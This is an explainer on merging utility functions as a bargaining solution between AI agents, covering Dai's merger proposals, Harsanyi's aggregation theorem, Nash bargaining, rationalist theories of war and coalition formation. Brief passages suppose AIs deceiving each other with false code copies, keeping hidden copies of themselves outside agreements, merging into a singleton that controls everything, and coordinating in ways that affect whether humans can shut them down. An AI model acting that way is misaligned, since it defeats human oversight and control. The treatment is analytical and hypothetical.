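# Merging Utility Functions as a Bargaining Solution Between AI Agents

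## What merging two agents would mean

Merging utility functions is a proposed way for two AI agents with different goals to settle a conflict. Together they build a new agent, give it a goal that combines both of theirs, and hand it everything they control. The idea has circulated among people who study advanced AI since at least 2008, and it rests on older work in economics about how two people bargain and how a group should make decisions.

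The usual example is an AI that wants only paperclips meeting an AI that wants only staples. Dai (2008) used it in the mailing-list post *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. The two goals conflict because the same matter cannot become both paperclips and staples. The conflict is only partial, because a destructive war could leave both AIs worse off than a deal would.

The AIs can fight, and the winner keeps whatever the war has not destroyed. They can trade, staying separate but agreeing on a division of the universe and exchanging materials when both gain. Or they can merge, as Dai had suggested earlier in 2008, by building a third AI and transferring their assets to it. The wiki entry *Values handshakes*, titled with another name for the same idea, quotes an essay by Scott Alexander that describes a similar deal. In his version, two AIs know that one has a 60% chance of winning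 a war and the other 40%, and both rewrite themselves into an agent that pursues their two goals in a 60–40 mix. The idea also appears in the forecasting scenario AI 2027, where, according to the commentary *AI 2027 Response*, two rival AIs build a common successor with a mixture of their values.

The original agents are the parties to the merge, and the agent they build or become is the successor. The parties don't have to be AIs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) applies the same mathematics to two nations considering deploying a powerful AI system together, and to a couple who give their household robot conflicting commands.

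### Utility and probability

The standard way to write down two goals so that they can be combined is to express each as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Suppose the paperclip AI assigns 0 to a universe without paperclips, 7 to a universe that is half paperclips, and 10 to a universe made entirely of paperclips. Its expected utility from a gamble is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. A 60% chance of the whole universe, with nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 6, so the AI prefers a guaranteed half. At an 80% chance, the expected utility is 8, so the AI prefers the gamble. An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility is an expected utility maximizer.

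The numbers are less mysterious than they look. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, sets out the classic result of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which starts from an agent's preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. The preferences have to meet four conditions:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness).
- If it ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it ranks C at least as high as A (transitivity).
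- If B lies between A and C in its ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to it as B (continuity).
- If one mixes the same third lottery into both A and B, in the same proportion, its preference between them stays as it was (independence).

Any agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The proof constructs this function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. For every outcome in between, there is a lottery over the best and the worst that the agent likes exactly as much, and the outcome's utility is the probability of the best outcome in that lottery. On a scale from 0 to 10, the paperclip AI's figure of 7 for half the universe therefore means that the AI is indifferent between half the universe for certain and a 70% chance of all of it.

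The endpoints 0 and 1 were chosen for convenience, and 0 and 10, or −40 and 300, would predict the same choices. In the notation of Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, if u is a utility function for some person, then so is au + b for any positive number a and any number b. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Each number describes how one agent ranks its own prospects, so a 10 on the paperclip AI's scale can't be compared with a 10 on the staple AI's scale. The two agents' separate choices don't determine how to convert one scale to the other.

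Expected utility also depends on probabilities, and agents can differ in these as much as in their goals. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it makes the observations in question. In an example from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), Alice and Bob are about to share a cake that neither has seen. Alice gives a 90% probability that it is red and 10% that it is green, while Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Each would judge any plan for dividing the cake by their own probabilities, so the same plan can look good to both for incompatible reasons. Critch and Russell assume that each knows the other's beliefs and still does not wish to revise their own, so their priors remain different.

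### What the parties can reach together

A small case makes the remaining terms concrete. The paperclip AI and the staple AI have three options.

| Option | Worth to the paperclip AI | Worth to the staple AI |
|---|---|---|
| All paperclips | 10 | 0 |
| Compromise | 7 | 7 |
| All staples | 0 | 10 |

The compromise could be the half-and-half universe described above, if the staple AI values staples the way the paperclip AI values paperclips. On a graph with the paperclip AI's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the staple AI's on the vertical axis, a universe of all paperclips is at (10, 0), a universe of all staples is at (0, 10), and the compromise is at (7, 7).

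The parties can also choose by lottery. If they toss a fair coin between the two extremes, each has an even chance of getting 10 or 0, for an expected utility of 5. This puts them at (5, 5), halfway along the straight line between the extremes. Nash pointed out that two bargainers can reach every point on the line between any two available options by adjusting the probabilities. Lotteries over all three options let the parties reach every point on or inside the triangle that has those options as its corners.

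An option is Pareto optimal if no other option would make one party better off and none worse off. The coin flip is not Pareto optimal, because it gives each party 5 and the compromise gives each 7. All three original options are Pareto optimal, including the two lopsided ones. For example, any change from the all-paperclips outcome that raises the staple AI above 0 makes the paperclip AI worse off. Pareto optimality therefore rules out waste but does not limit how unequal the result may be.

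Critch and Russell use the definition just given, but in his earlier paper Critch rejects an option only if another is better for both parties. Under that looser definition, (10, 0) would count as Pareto optimal even if (10, 3) were available.

The frontier is the set of all Pareto optimal combinations of the parties' expected utilities. Here it consists of two line segments, one from (0, 10) to the compromise at (7, 7) and the other from the compromise to (10, 0). Each point on the frontier is a lottery between the compromise and one of the extremes. For instance, a fair coin flip between the compromise and all paperclips yields (8.5, 3.5). Any lottery that gives some chance to both extremes is below the frontier, because both parties could gain by shifting probability from the extremes to the compromise.

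Rescaling an agent's utilities by a positive number does not change which options are Pareto optimal, but it can change which option has the highest total utility. Suppose we multiply the staple AI's utilities by 100, which leaves all its choices the same. The options become (10, 0), (7, 700) and (0, 1000). The same three options are Pareto optimal, and the same lotteries make up the frontier. On the original scales, the compromise has the highest total, 14 against 10 for either extreme. On the new scales, all staples has the highest total, 1,000 against 707 for the compromise. Anyone who wants to add utilities must therefore first decide how much each party's unit counts, and the multipliers that set this are the weights.

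What the parties will accept also depends on what happens if they fail to agree. The disagreement point is the pair of expected utilities they get without a deal. If a war would leave neither paperclips nor staples, that point is (0, 0). Suppose instead that each AI has an even chance of winning, and that the war does enough damage to leave the winner with an outcome worth 8 and the loser with nothing. The disagreement point is then (4, 4). Both AIs still gain from the compromise, but the staple AI would now rather fight than accept all paperclips. It would agree to a lottery between the compromise and all paperclips only if the compromise had a probability of at least 4/7.

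Since the zero of a utility function is arbitrary, bargaining theorists often put it at the disagreement point, as Nash did. Each party's utility is then its gain from cooperating. If the disagreement point is (4, 4), the compromise gives each party a gain of 3.

Nash's original bargaining problem assumes that neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent, so if they fail to agree, each keeps what it already had. Two AIs that could go to war do not fit this assumption. When the parties can hurt each other, the disagreement point depends on what each would do to the other. Critch describes the fallback for two nations that cannot agree on a shared AI system as an arms race, in which each rushes to build its own and has less time to make it safe. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* cites the political scientist James Fearon's point that two states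 with perfect information should always prefer negotiating to fighting, on terms that roughly follow each side's chance of winning. States that misjudge each other's strength do not meet this strong condition.

### Goals, beliefs, memories and parameters

The word "merge" can refer to several operations, and two agents could carry out one of them without the others.

When agents merge their goals, the successor receives a utility function made from theirs. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, noted that minds able to modify themselves could each adopt the same combined utility function while keeping separate bodies, if they could verify and enforce the agreement.

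Merging beliefs combines the two agents' probabilities into one set for the successor. Dai treats this as a further step, with one weighted average for the priors and another for the utilities. His later post gives an example in which merging beliefs alone changes what the successor does. Two AIs with the same values find a safe with a combination lock, and every attempt to open it costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% confident in its own guess at the combination, but the guesses differ. On its own, each AI would try its guess, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from doing so. A successor with the average of the two priors gives each guess a probability of 45%. It expects only 1.35 from trying either, which is less than 2, so it leaves the safe shut.

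Memories are what each party has observed and learned. In Dai's original proposal, the parties transfer all their information and physical assets to the successor. If two agents start from the same prior and disagree only because they have seen different things, pooling their memories removes the disagreement. If they start from different priors, as Alice and Bob do about the cake, they can share every observation and still assign different probabilities.

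The parameters of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. Engineers also call them weights, but they are unrelated to the weights on the parties' utilities. One can average the parameters of two networks with the same architecture without writing down a utility function. Conversely, two AIs could agree on a merged goal and train a new network for it from scratch, with parameters that resemble neither of theirs. A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function describes an agent's choices. Hänni stresses that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not imply that the agent is internally built as a utility maximizer or has any concept of utility.

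### Four views of the successor

Four views compete on what the parties should build, if they should build anything.

- The successor should maximize a fixed weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, the form that the economist John Harsanyi derived in the 1950s for a group whose choices respect the preferences of its members.
- The weights should shift over time, according to Critch and Russell, so that the successor gives more priority to the party whose prior better predicted what it has observed.
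- The successor should have fairness built in, so that each party keeps a real chance of reaching its goal even where a maximizer of the weighted sum would back only one of them, as in a case that Dai constructed.
- The parties should not merge at all, and should remain separate agents that make their joint decisions by a procedure in which each does best by being honest and keeping to the rules.

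## Merging instead of trading by contract

Two AIs that can agree on a merged goal could presumably agree on a contract instead and stay separate. Whether it is worth building a successor with the merged goal therefore depends on how hard it would be for them to make and keep a contract.

In July 2008, Dai compared AIs with corporations. Two corporations that want to cooperate can trade or merge, and both have overhead costs. If they trade, they have to bargain over terms and enforce the contract, and they miss some worthwhile deals because each side knows things the other does not. A merger avoids some of these costs but increases agency costs, which continue for as long as the company exists. Agency costs arise when the people who act for an organisation have their own goals. For example, a manager may enlarge a department to gain status, and the owners then have to pay for supervision.

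AIs that trade would have the same costs as corporations that trade. Dai argued that AIs that merge would avoid ongoing agency costs. The original AIs only need to verify, while building the successor, that it will try to optimize the agreed utility function. Dai thought this much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. The parties can inspect each step of a new AI's construction, but an AI long running on its own hardware could show the others a false copy of its code.

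Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, one agent that controls everything, with a weighted average of all the original utility functions as its goal. He thought the process might stop at two blocs if the AIs could rewrite their own goals but not merge. They might need a trusted third party to check that everyone had made the agreed change, and with only two blocs left there would be no third party.

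He also noted that the argument seems to treat a mind as an optimization process, an assumption he had disputed elsewhere. He tentatively suggested that an AI might first satisfy the goals that do not fit this description, such as answering philosophical questions, and then treat its work on the remaining goals as optimization.

### What firms save by merging

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using a market is costly. Buyers have to find out prices, negotiate, and make a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with instructions from a manager, and it grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying from outside. In Coase's terms, Dai's claim is that the internal cost stays low at any size if everything inside the firm pursues one goal, so a firm could keep growing until it is the only one left. The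 economist Robin Hanson has said, however, that even perfectly matched values are consistent with quite poor coordination.

Later economists, including Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, started from the fact that no contract can cover every contingency. Whoever owns an asset decides how to use it in the cases the contract leaves open. When one firm buys another, the buyer gains this power, and the managers of the purchased firm have less reason to invest effort because the new owner can take the proceeds. A merger between human firms therefore moves the problem from the contract between them to the incentives of the purchased firm's managers.

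A successor AI that maximises a weighted sum of both parties' utility functions could handle unforeseen events better than a contract. Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI divide the galaxies by contract, and one region turns out to be far richer in iron than either expected. The contract may have no clause for this, and each AI will favour the reading that suits it. A successor can work out which use of the iron gives the higher weighted sum. This helps the parties only if the utility functions they put into it also express what they want in cases they never considered.

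Dai made a broader claim in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. He thought AIs would likely coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, and gave merging as one example of how they might do so. Since coordination would give AIs a competitive advantage, he expected it to affect both human law and the design of AIs that humans can shut down.

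One objection is that an AI may have no explicit utility function to merge. Its goals may be encoded in the parameters of a neural network, in a form that is hard to write down. Dai replied that the parties could instead isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals, and then optimize for a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He expected AIs that could separate out their goals in this way to outcompete those that could not. This reply is a conjecture about AIs nobody has built, and it requires that the separation not make them much less intelligent.

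In June 2019 Dai described a second way for agents to coordinate easily, without explicit utility functions. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, he suggested that copies of one artificial general intelligence, all aligned to the same person, could take over much larger parts of the economy than companies own today. *What fully automated firms will look like* extends this idea to firms in which millions of copies share everything they know and look from the outside like one intelligence.

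People disagree about how easily AIs could share knowledge. In a discussion of the post *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right*, one participant claimed that instances of the AI model Claude can merge and share context far more easily than humans can. Another replied that the text one instance is working with can be copied into another, but the second eventually runs out of room. Changing the parameters instead might make the model forget what it had learned before. The disagreement is about copies of the same model, but it also matters for parties with different goals, because merging removes the problems caused by hidden information only if the successor can take in and use what both parties knew.

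### Why parties fight when a deal would be cheaper

A failed contract is most harmful when the alternative is war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states ever fight when both would normally prefer a settlement. He argued that only two mechanisms fully explain this failure: states have private information about their strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they cannot credibly commit to keeping a deal they both prefer.

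Fearon also considered disputes over things the parties cannot divide, such as which prince should sit on the throne of Spain. He found this a less compelling explanation for war, partly because states could take turns or choose at random. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that such disputes are also commitment problems. Both sides would do better with a lottery that gave each the same chance of winning the throne as war would, without the destruction. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which saves two companies the cost of going to court but is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling.

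Dai describes two countries, A and B, which both know that A would conquer B with a probability of 0.9 and that a war would cost each of them 1 trillion dollars. They could roll a ten-sided die instead, with nine faces for A and one for B. But if nobody can enforce the result, A will go to war anyway after losing the roll, so B loses its independence with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

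Dai did not say what control of B is worth. If each side values it at $20 trillion, the expected payoffs in trillions of dollars are as follows.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| War | 17 | 1 |
| Die roll with a binding result | 18 | 2 |
| Die roll that A can ignore | 19.7 | 0.1 |

B does better by fighting at once than by accepting a roll that A can ignore, so the countries go to war and each loses the trillion dollars that a binding roll would have saved. A would be better off if it could not cheat, since it would then receive 18 instead of 17. Better information would not help, because both sides already know the odds.

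Dai also considered a deal in which B gives up without a fight and receives compensation for its lost 10% chance. The deal fails in the same way, because A can confiscate the compensation once it controls B.

Suppose A and B instead transfer their armies to a successor that rolls the die and carries out the result. A no longer has an army it could use to overturn a bad roll. This replaces a promise about future behaviour with a single transfer, although A and B still have to build the successor securely and make sure that neither holds anything back.

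Merging helps less with Fearon's first mechanism, private information and the incentive to misrepresent it. A party negotiating over the successor's goal has the same reason to exaggerate its strength as one negotiating over a border, and it may also lie about its own goals. Once the successor exists, nobody has a separate interest in hiding information from it. Before then, misrepresentation can prevent the parties from agreeing to a good merger, just as it can prevent states from agreeing to a good treaty.

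### When power shifts

Commitment becomes harder when one party is growing stronger. Powell showed that a declining power may attack even if both sides have complete information, because the rising power cannot credibly promise to remain generous.

Suppose a rising AI has a 30% chance of winning a war today but will soon have a 70% chance, and that war destroys a fifth of everything. By fighting now, the declining AI can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the total. If it waits, the rising AI can insist on 0.56, because it could then get that much by fighting, and the declining AI would be left with 0.44. Even if the rising AI offers everything it has today, this brief concession will not make up for the permanent loss if the declining AI cares enough about the long run.

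In Powell's model, a sufficiently patient declining party fights when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the other side's probability of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. In the example, Δ is 0.4 and d is 0.2, so the declining AI attacks because 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 is greater than 0.2.

The parties could avoid this war by merging before the shift. The rising AI can expect only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from a war today. Both would therefore gain from a successor that permanently gave the declining AI between 0.56 and 0.76 of the total and the rising AI the rest. An ordinary contract with the same shares would fail, because the rising AI could demand new terms as soon as it was strong enough.

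Powell describes another cost that a merger could remove. Parties that stay separate and armed must keep spending enough on their forces to deter each other. If this costs more over the long run than trying to eliminate the threat, a state may prefer to fight. A successor that holds all the weapons would not need to deter any of the original parties.

### When a contract does as well

The parties can do all of this without merging if they can enforce a contract in some other way. For example, each could deposit a bond that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement. In the die example, A expects to gain 17 trillion dollars by attacking after a lost roll, so its bond would have to exceed that amount. The holder must also be able to keep the bond from A. Two companies' software agents may be able to find such a holder, but the two strongest powers in the world may not. Dai noticed the same problem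 in the case where only two blocs remain.

With escrow, both parties deposit what they owe with a third party, who releases the deposits together. This suits a single exchange of goods. It works less well for a promise never to attack, because the parties never finish keeping that promise.

AIs might also read each other's programs. Suppose each AI runs a program that keeps the agreement if it can confirm that the other's program will too. An AI that planned to cheat would reveal the plan in its code and lose the other's cooperation. If the AIs can verify this and share their information, they can commit to any joint plan that a successor would have carried out. Merging would then add little to what they can achieve, and they would choose between merging and a contract based on which takes fewer resources.

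The difficulty here is the one Dai raised about existing AIs. Each party has to know that the other is running the code it disclosed and will not replace it later. An AI that can copy itself might also keep a hidden copy outside the agreement. This threatens a merger as well, since a party could transfer its known assets to the successor while the hidden copy kept pursuing the old goal.

Merging works better than a contract when the future holds many cases that the parties cannot write into a contract, when power shifts quickly, or when no outsider is strong enough to enforce a deal. It also requires that checking a new AI be easier than monitoring an old one. A contract works as well as merging when the terms are simple, each side can detect a breach, and the penalty exceeds what a party could gain by cheating.

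### When many parties have to agree

Dai's conclusion about a whole society of AIs raises a further problem, because a party may gain by letting others join first. In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) studies this problem with a mathematical model of binding agreements. Heitzig uses a group of countries that link their carbon markets as the running example, but also discusses software agents.

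In the model, groups that have signed an agreement can sign a larger one together, so agreements can be nested. Everyone covered by a new agreement must consent to it. If a group ends its agreement, every larger agreement that contains it ends too, because one of the signatories no longer exists. Once a group has signed, it acts as a single player that maximizes its joint payoff. A binding agreement in this model therefore provides much of what Dai wanted from a successor.

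Heitzig proves that once the parties reach an agreement covering everybody, it lasts, however patient they are and even if a single member is allowed to end an agreement. Whether they reach one is harder to establish and depends partly on the rule for sharing the surplus. The signatories divide what each new agreement adds to the arrangement in force when they sign, so that arrangement is the disagreement point.

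In an example with three identical parties, each receives 2.5 per period without an agreement. If A and B sign an agreement and C stays out, A and B receive 3 each, while C receives 4.5 because it benefits from their cooperation without contributing as much. An agreement among all three raises the total from 10.5 to 13.5, and the parties divide the increase equally.

| How all three come to agree | A | B | C |
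|---|---|---|---|
| They sign together at the start | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| A and B sign first, and C joins later | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

Every party would like to be the one that joins last. Heitzig shows that three parties still reach a full agreement. For more than three, he proves this only under further conditions, for example if the parties are impatient enough, or if everyone prefers every possible full agreement to every partial one. Otherwise the parties might form and dissolve partial agreements forever. An earlier version of the model produced a four-party example of this, but Heitzig's current definitions exclude it because they rule out any cycle that runs on a fixed schedule. Whether the parties could keep cycling at random is an open question. Some other results have not yet been rechecked under the new definitions.

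Faster negotiation does not obviously help. If the parties can reconsider their agreements every few seconds, each loses almost nothing by going another round without a full agreement, so each can hold out for better terms. Heitzig considers the most realistic case to be one where negotiation is rapid and members can leave whenever they like. He cannot prove that a full agreement must form in that case, but he also cannot construct an example in which it does not.

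As a remedy, he proposes changing what the parties divide. Under the ordinary rule, they share the increase in payoffs per period. A full agreement makes everyone better off by that measure, but a party may still refuse it because it expects more from waiting. Under a far-sighted rule, they share the increase in expected long-run payoffs, which already includes what each could expect from waiting. If the signatories of every agreement are also jointly no worse off in the long run for having signed it, then no one gains from ending an agreement, and n parties reach a full agreement in at most n − 1 moves. The rule is hard to compute, and it may require side payments that grow very large as the parties become more patient. The model places no limit on such payments.

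For software agents, Heitzig recommends the far-sighted rule and agreements that members cannot leave without the others' consent. An agent can normally stop complying on its own, but escrow, bonds forfeited on exit, and execution by a shared protocol are easy ways to make leaving depend on the others. Agents could use these instead of building a successor, though Heitzig assumes in the model that members who stay also comply.

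The model also leaves out private information, mistakes, and changes in the environment, so its agents never get stuck in a bad agreement that is hard to leave. Real agents could, and an irreversible merger carries the same risk. Heitzig adds that a grand coalition can be efficient for its members and still be a cartel from everyone else's point of view. In one of his examples, the players are competing firms, and the full agreement is an industry-wide cartel.

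## Why the merged goal would be a weighted sum

A successor could combine two utility functions in many ways, such as maximizing their product or maximizing whichever is lower. The main argument for a weighted sum comes from welfare economics. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) asked how a society's ranking of policies should depend on its members' preferences.

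Applied to a merge, his theorem has three assumptions:

- Each party is an expected utility maximizer.
- The successor is also an expected utility maximizer. It ranks the same lotteries over the same outcomes as the parties do, and everyone agrees on the probabilities.
- If every party is indifferent between two lotteries, the successor is indifferent too.

Harsanyi proved that the successor's utility function U must then have the form

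U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

Here u₁ to uₙ are the parties' utility functions and c₁ to cₙ are the weights. The number c₀ is the same for every outcome, so it never affects a choice.

The third assumption, which economists call Pareto Indifference, does not guarantee that the successor will help anyone. Hänni points out that a successor could satisfy it by maximizing the negative of the sum of the parties' utilities. In the earlier example with three options, this successor would value the compromise at −14 and each extreme at −10, so it would reject the compromise. Stronger unanimity conditions rule out such a successor.

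| Condition | What it requires of the successor | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto Indifference | It is indifferent whenever all parties are | Positive, negative or zero |
| Semistrong Pareto | It ranks A at least as high as B whenever all parties do | Positive or zero |
| Strong Pareto | It also strictly prefers A if at least one of those parties does | Positive |

Harsanyi's 1955 proof used only Pareto Indifference, although he suggested a stronger condition in a footnote. According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), he first used the full Strong Pareto condition in 1992.

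More than one set of weights can sometimes describe the same successor. For instance, if both parties have the same utility function, a 50–50 split and a 90–10 split lead to the same choices. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) gives a condition that prevents this: for each party, there must be two lotteries such that the party prefers one and everyone else is indifferent between them. The paperclip AI and the staple AI meet this condition, so their weights are unique, except that multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no choice.

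### How the proof works

A fourth option helps show why unanimity leads to a sum. Suppose the two AIs could also choose a badly managed compromise worth 6 to each. A lottery with a 50% chance of the good compromise and a 25% chance of each extreme would give each AI the same expected utility, 0.5 × 7 + 0.25 × 10 = 6. Both AIs are indifferent between the lottery and the bad compromise, so the successor must be indifferent too.

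This excludes many ways of combining the two goals. If the successor's utility were the product of the parties' utilities, it would assign 36 to the bad compromise, 49 to the good one and 0 to each extreme. The lottery would be worth only 24.5, so the successor would choose the bad compromise over the lottery, though neither party has a reason to. It would make the same choice if its utility were the lower of the two parties' utilities. With an equally weighted average, both the lottery and the bad compromise are worth 6.

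Hänni's proof generalizes this to any finite number of outcomes and parties:

1. Write each utility function as a list of numbers, with one number per outcome. Add a list that contains only ones.
2. Split the successor's list into two parts. One part is a weighted sum of the lists from step 1. The other, called the remainder here, is perpendicular to all of them, which means that multiplying it by any of those lists, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives zero.
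3. Start from a lottery that gives every outcome the same probability. Change these probabilities by a small multiple of the remainder. They still add up to 1, because the remainder is perpendicular to the list of ones.
4. No party's expected utility changes, because the remainder is also perpendicular to every party's list. By Pareto Indifference, the successor's expected utility can't change either.
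5. The successor's expected utility does change, however, unless every number in the remainder is zero. The successor's list is therefore a weighted sum of the parties' lists plus a constant.

With the four options above, suppose the successor assigns 5 to each extreme, 7 to the good compromise and 8 to the bad one. It starts with a 25% chance of each option, then raises the chance of the bad compromise to 33% and lowers the good one to 21% and each extreme to 23%. Each party still expects 5.75, but the successor's expected utility rises from 6.25 to 6.41, so the successor must have a preference that it did not get from either party.

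Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a more intuitive argument. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Under one plan, a coin flip decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. Under another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Under either plan, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent between the plans, so the group must be too. If two coconuts are worth 0 to the group, then the value of pleasing both people must equal the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob.

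Someone who cares about equality may reject this step, because the first plan always treats Ann and Bob alike and the second never does. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves mentions this as a principled reason to reject unanimity conditions that apply before a lottery's outcome is known.

The fruit argument also assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Hänni's proof does not need this assumption, which fails for the two AIs because the universe can't be all paperclips and all staples at once.

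### When unanimity holds only approximately

Two AIs are unlikely to build a successor that respects unanimity perfectly. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, asks what happens if it makes small errors. He assumes that whenever every party ranks option x at least as high as option y, the successor's utilities satisfy

U(x) ≥ U(y) − ε

The successor may therefore prefer y, but by at most ε. Nascimento proves that this holds exactly when U is within ε/2, at every option, of a constant plus a weighted sum of the parties' utilities with no negative weights.

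For example, the successor that overvalues the bad compromise assigns it 8, but assigns 6 to the lottery that both parties like just as much. This gap of 2 is the successor's largest violation of unanimity, so some weighted sum must be within 1 of each of its utilities. Adding half of each party's utility and then 1 gives 6 for each extreme, 8 for the good compromise and 7 for the bad one. Each of these differs from the successor's utility by exactly 1.

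The bound is useful only if ε is small compared with the difference between the successor's best and worst options. If both parties are indifferent to everything the successor cares about, ε is as large as that difference, and the bound is uninformative. Even when ε is small, one party's weight might be zero. Nascimento shows that a natural relaxation of Strong Pareto does not prevent this, and he needs a more demanding condition to make every weight positive. He also assumes that the parties and the successor are expected utility maximizers, so his result covers mistakes about unanimity but not other kinds of inconsistency.

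### The argument from the frontier

Another argument for a weighted sum does not assume that the successor maximizes expected utility. The blog post *A fungibility theorem* presents it as a theorem by Stuart Armstrong. The post is about one person torn between several values, such as their own welfare and the survival of civilization, but the mathematics is the same for several parties.

Each option is now a policy, a complete plan for what to do in every situation. Each party rates a policy by its own expected utility if the successor follows it. Armstrong's theorem requires that the successor can mix policies. For any two policies and any probability p, there must be a third that gives every party p times its expected utility from the first plus (1 − p) times its expected utility from the second. A lottery between the two policies does this. Under this condition, every Pareto optimal policy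 maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, with no negative weights.

For two parties, the proof is easy to see on a graph. Points that are better for both parties than a point on the frontier, such as the compromise at (7, 7), lie above and to the right of it, and none of them is reachable. Because the parties can use lotteries, the set of reachable points has no dents. A straight line can therefore be drawn through (7, 7) with every reachable point on or below it and every point that is better for both above it. All points on this line have the same weighted sum, for weights that depend on its slope, and no reachable point has a higher one.

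The argument depends on lotteries. Suppose the compromise were worth only 4 to each AI and the AIs could not use lotteries. The compromise would still be Pareto optimal, because either extreme leaves one AI with nothing. But no weights would select it, since at least one extreme always has a weighted sum of 5 or more. If the AIs can toss a coin between the extremes, each can expect 5, and the compromise is no longer Pareto optimal.

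We can also use the proof in reverse, as Diffractor explains in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*. Given an outcome, we can work out how much weight each party has in the collective utility function that the outcome maximizes.

Armstrong's theorem has weaker assumptions than Harsanyi's and a weaker conclusion. In Harsanyi's theorem, the successor agent ranks all lotteries consistently, so the same weights apply to every choice it could face. Armstrong's theorem provides weights for one set of available policies, and another set may require different weights. One commenter on *A fungibility theorem* gave the example of the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

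Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0). With the original three options, the Nash bargaining solution is the compromise, which maximizes a weighted sum only if the paperclip AI's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. Now suppose there are only two options, and lotteries between them. One is worth 40 to the paperclip AI and nothing to the staple AI, and the other is worth 10 to the staple AI and nothing to the paperclip AI. The Nash bargaining solution is then a fair coin flip, which yields (20, 5). The coin flip maximizes a weighted sum only if the paperclip AI's weight is 0.2. With that weight, a successor facing the original options would choose all staples, so no fixed weights match the Nash solution in both cases.

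A participant in the same discussion replied that the parties could choose one policy in advance for all the situations they might face. There would then be a single set of policies and a single set of weights. This would also prevent the waste that occurs when a successor trades off the parties' interests at different rates. For example, suppose the successor gives up 2 units of the staple AI's utility to gain 1 for the paperclip AI in one galaxy, and gives up 2 units of the paperclip AI's utility to gain 1 for the staple AI in another. Reversing both decisions would make each party better off by 1 unit.

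The first commenter objected that the parties must work out which policy they want before they can find weights that lead to it. By then, they could program the AI to carry out the bargaining solution directly. Whether a weighted sum is useful therefore depends on whether the parties can agree on weights before solving the whole problem.

Dai and others also pointed out that whether a policy is Pareto optimal depends on the beliefs used to evaluate it, so a plan that looks efficient today may not have looked efficient yesterday. Armstrong's theorem still applies if each party uses its own probabilities, but the weighted sum may then not be the expected value of a single utility function under a single set of beliefs.

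### Why weights need a scale

Let w be the paperclip AI's weight and 1 − w the staple AI's. The three original options then have the following weighted sums.

| Option | Weighted sum | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All paperclips | 10w | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Compromise | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| All staples | 10(1 − w) | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The compromise has the highest weighted sum whenever w is between 0.3 and 0.7, so the parties don't need to agree on exact weights within that range. At exactly 0.7, the compromise ties with making only paperclips and with every lottery between the two, so the weights alone don't determine what the successor does.

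This range depends on the scales, since rescaling one party's utilities can change which option has the highest weighted sum. If we multiply the paperclip AI's utilities by ten, a successor with equal weights chooses all paperclips, which has a weighted sum of 50, compared with 38.5 for the compromise. To get the compromise again, the parties would have to lower the paperclip AI's weight to between about 0.04 and 0.19.

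Equal weights mean nothing without agreed scales, and neither theorem tells the parties which scales to use or what the weights should be.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a related objection to Harsanyi's theorem, that the weights might depend on the utility functions they multiply, in which case the formula is not the utilitarian rule Harsanyi wanted to justify. To answer this, d'Aspremont and Mongin consider all the utility functions that represent each person's preferences, instead of only one per person. They require the group to compare options only by the utility numbers that these functions assign. The weights are then the same whichever functions one starts with. If the group must also ignore who receives which number, the weights are equal.

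This result does not solve the scale problem for two AIs. In d'Aspremont and Mongin's framework, multiplying one person's utilities by ten can change the group's choice, so it matters which utility function represents that person. The parties could agree to count each other's units equally, but they would still have to decide how large each AI's unit is.

### Whether the sum measures welfare

Harsanyi presented his theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that he had shown only that the group maximizes a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. These utilities describe choices between lotteries and need not be proportional to well-being.

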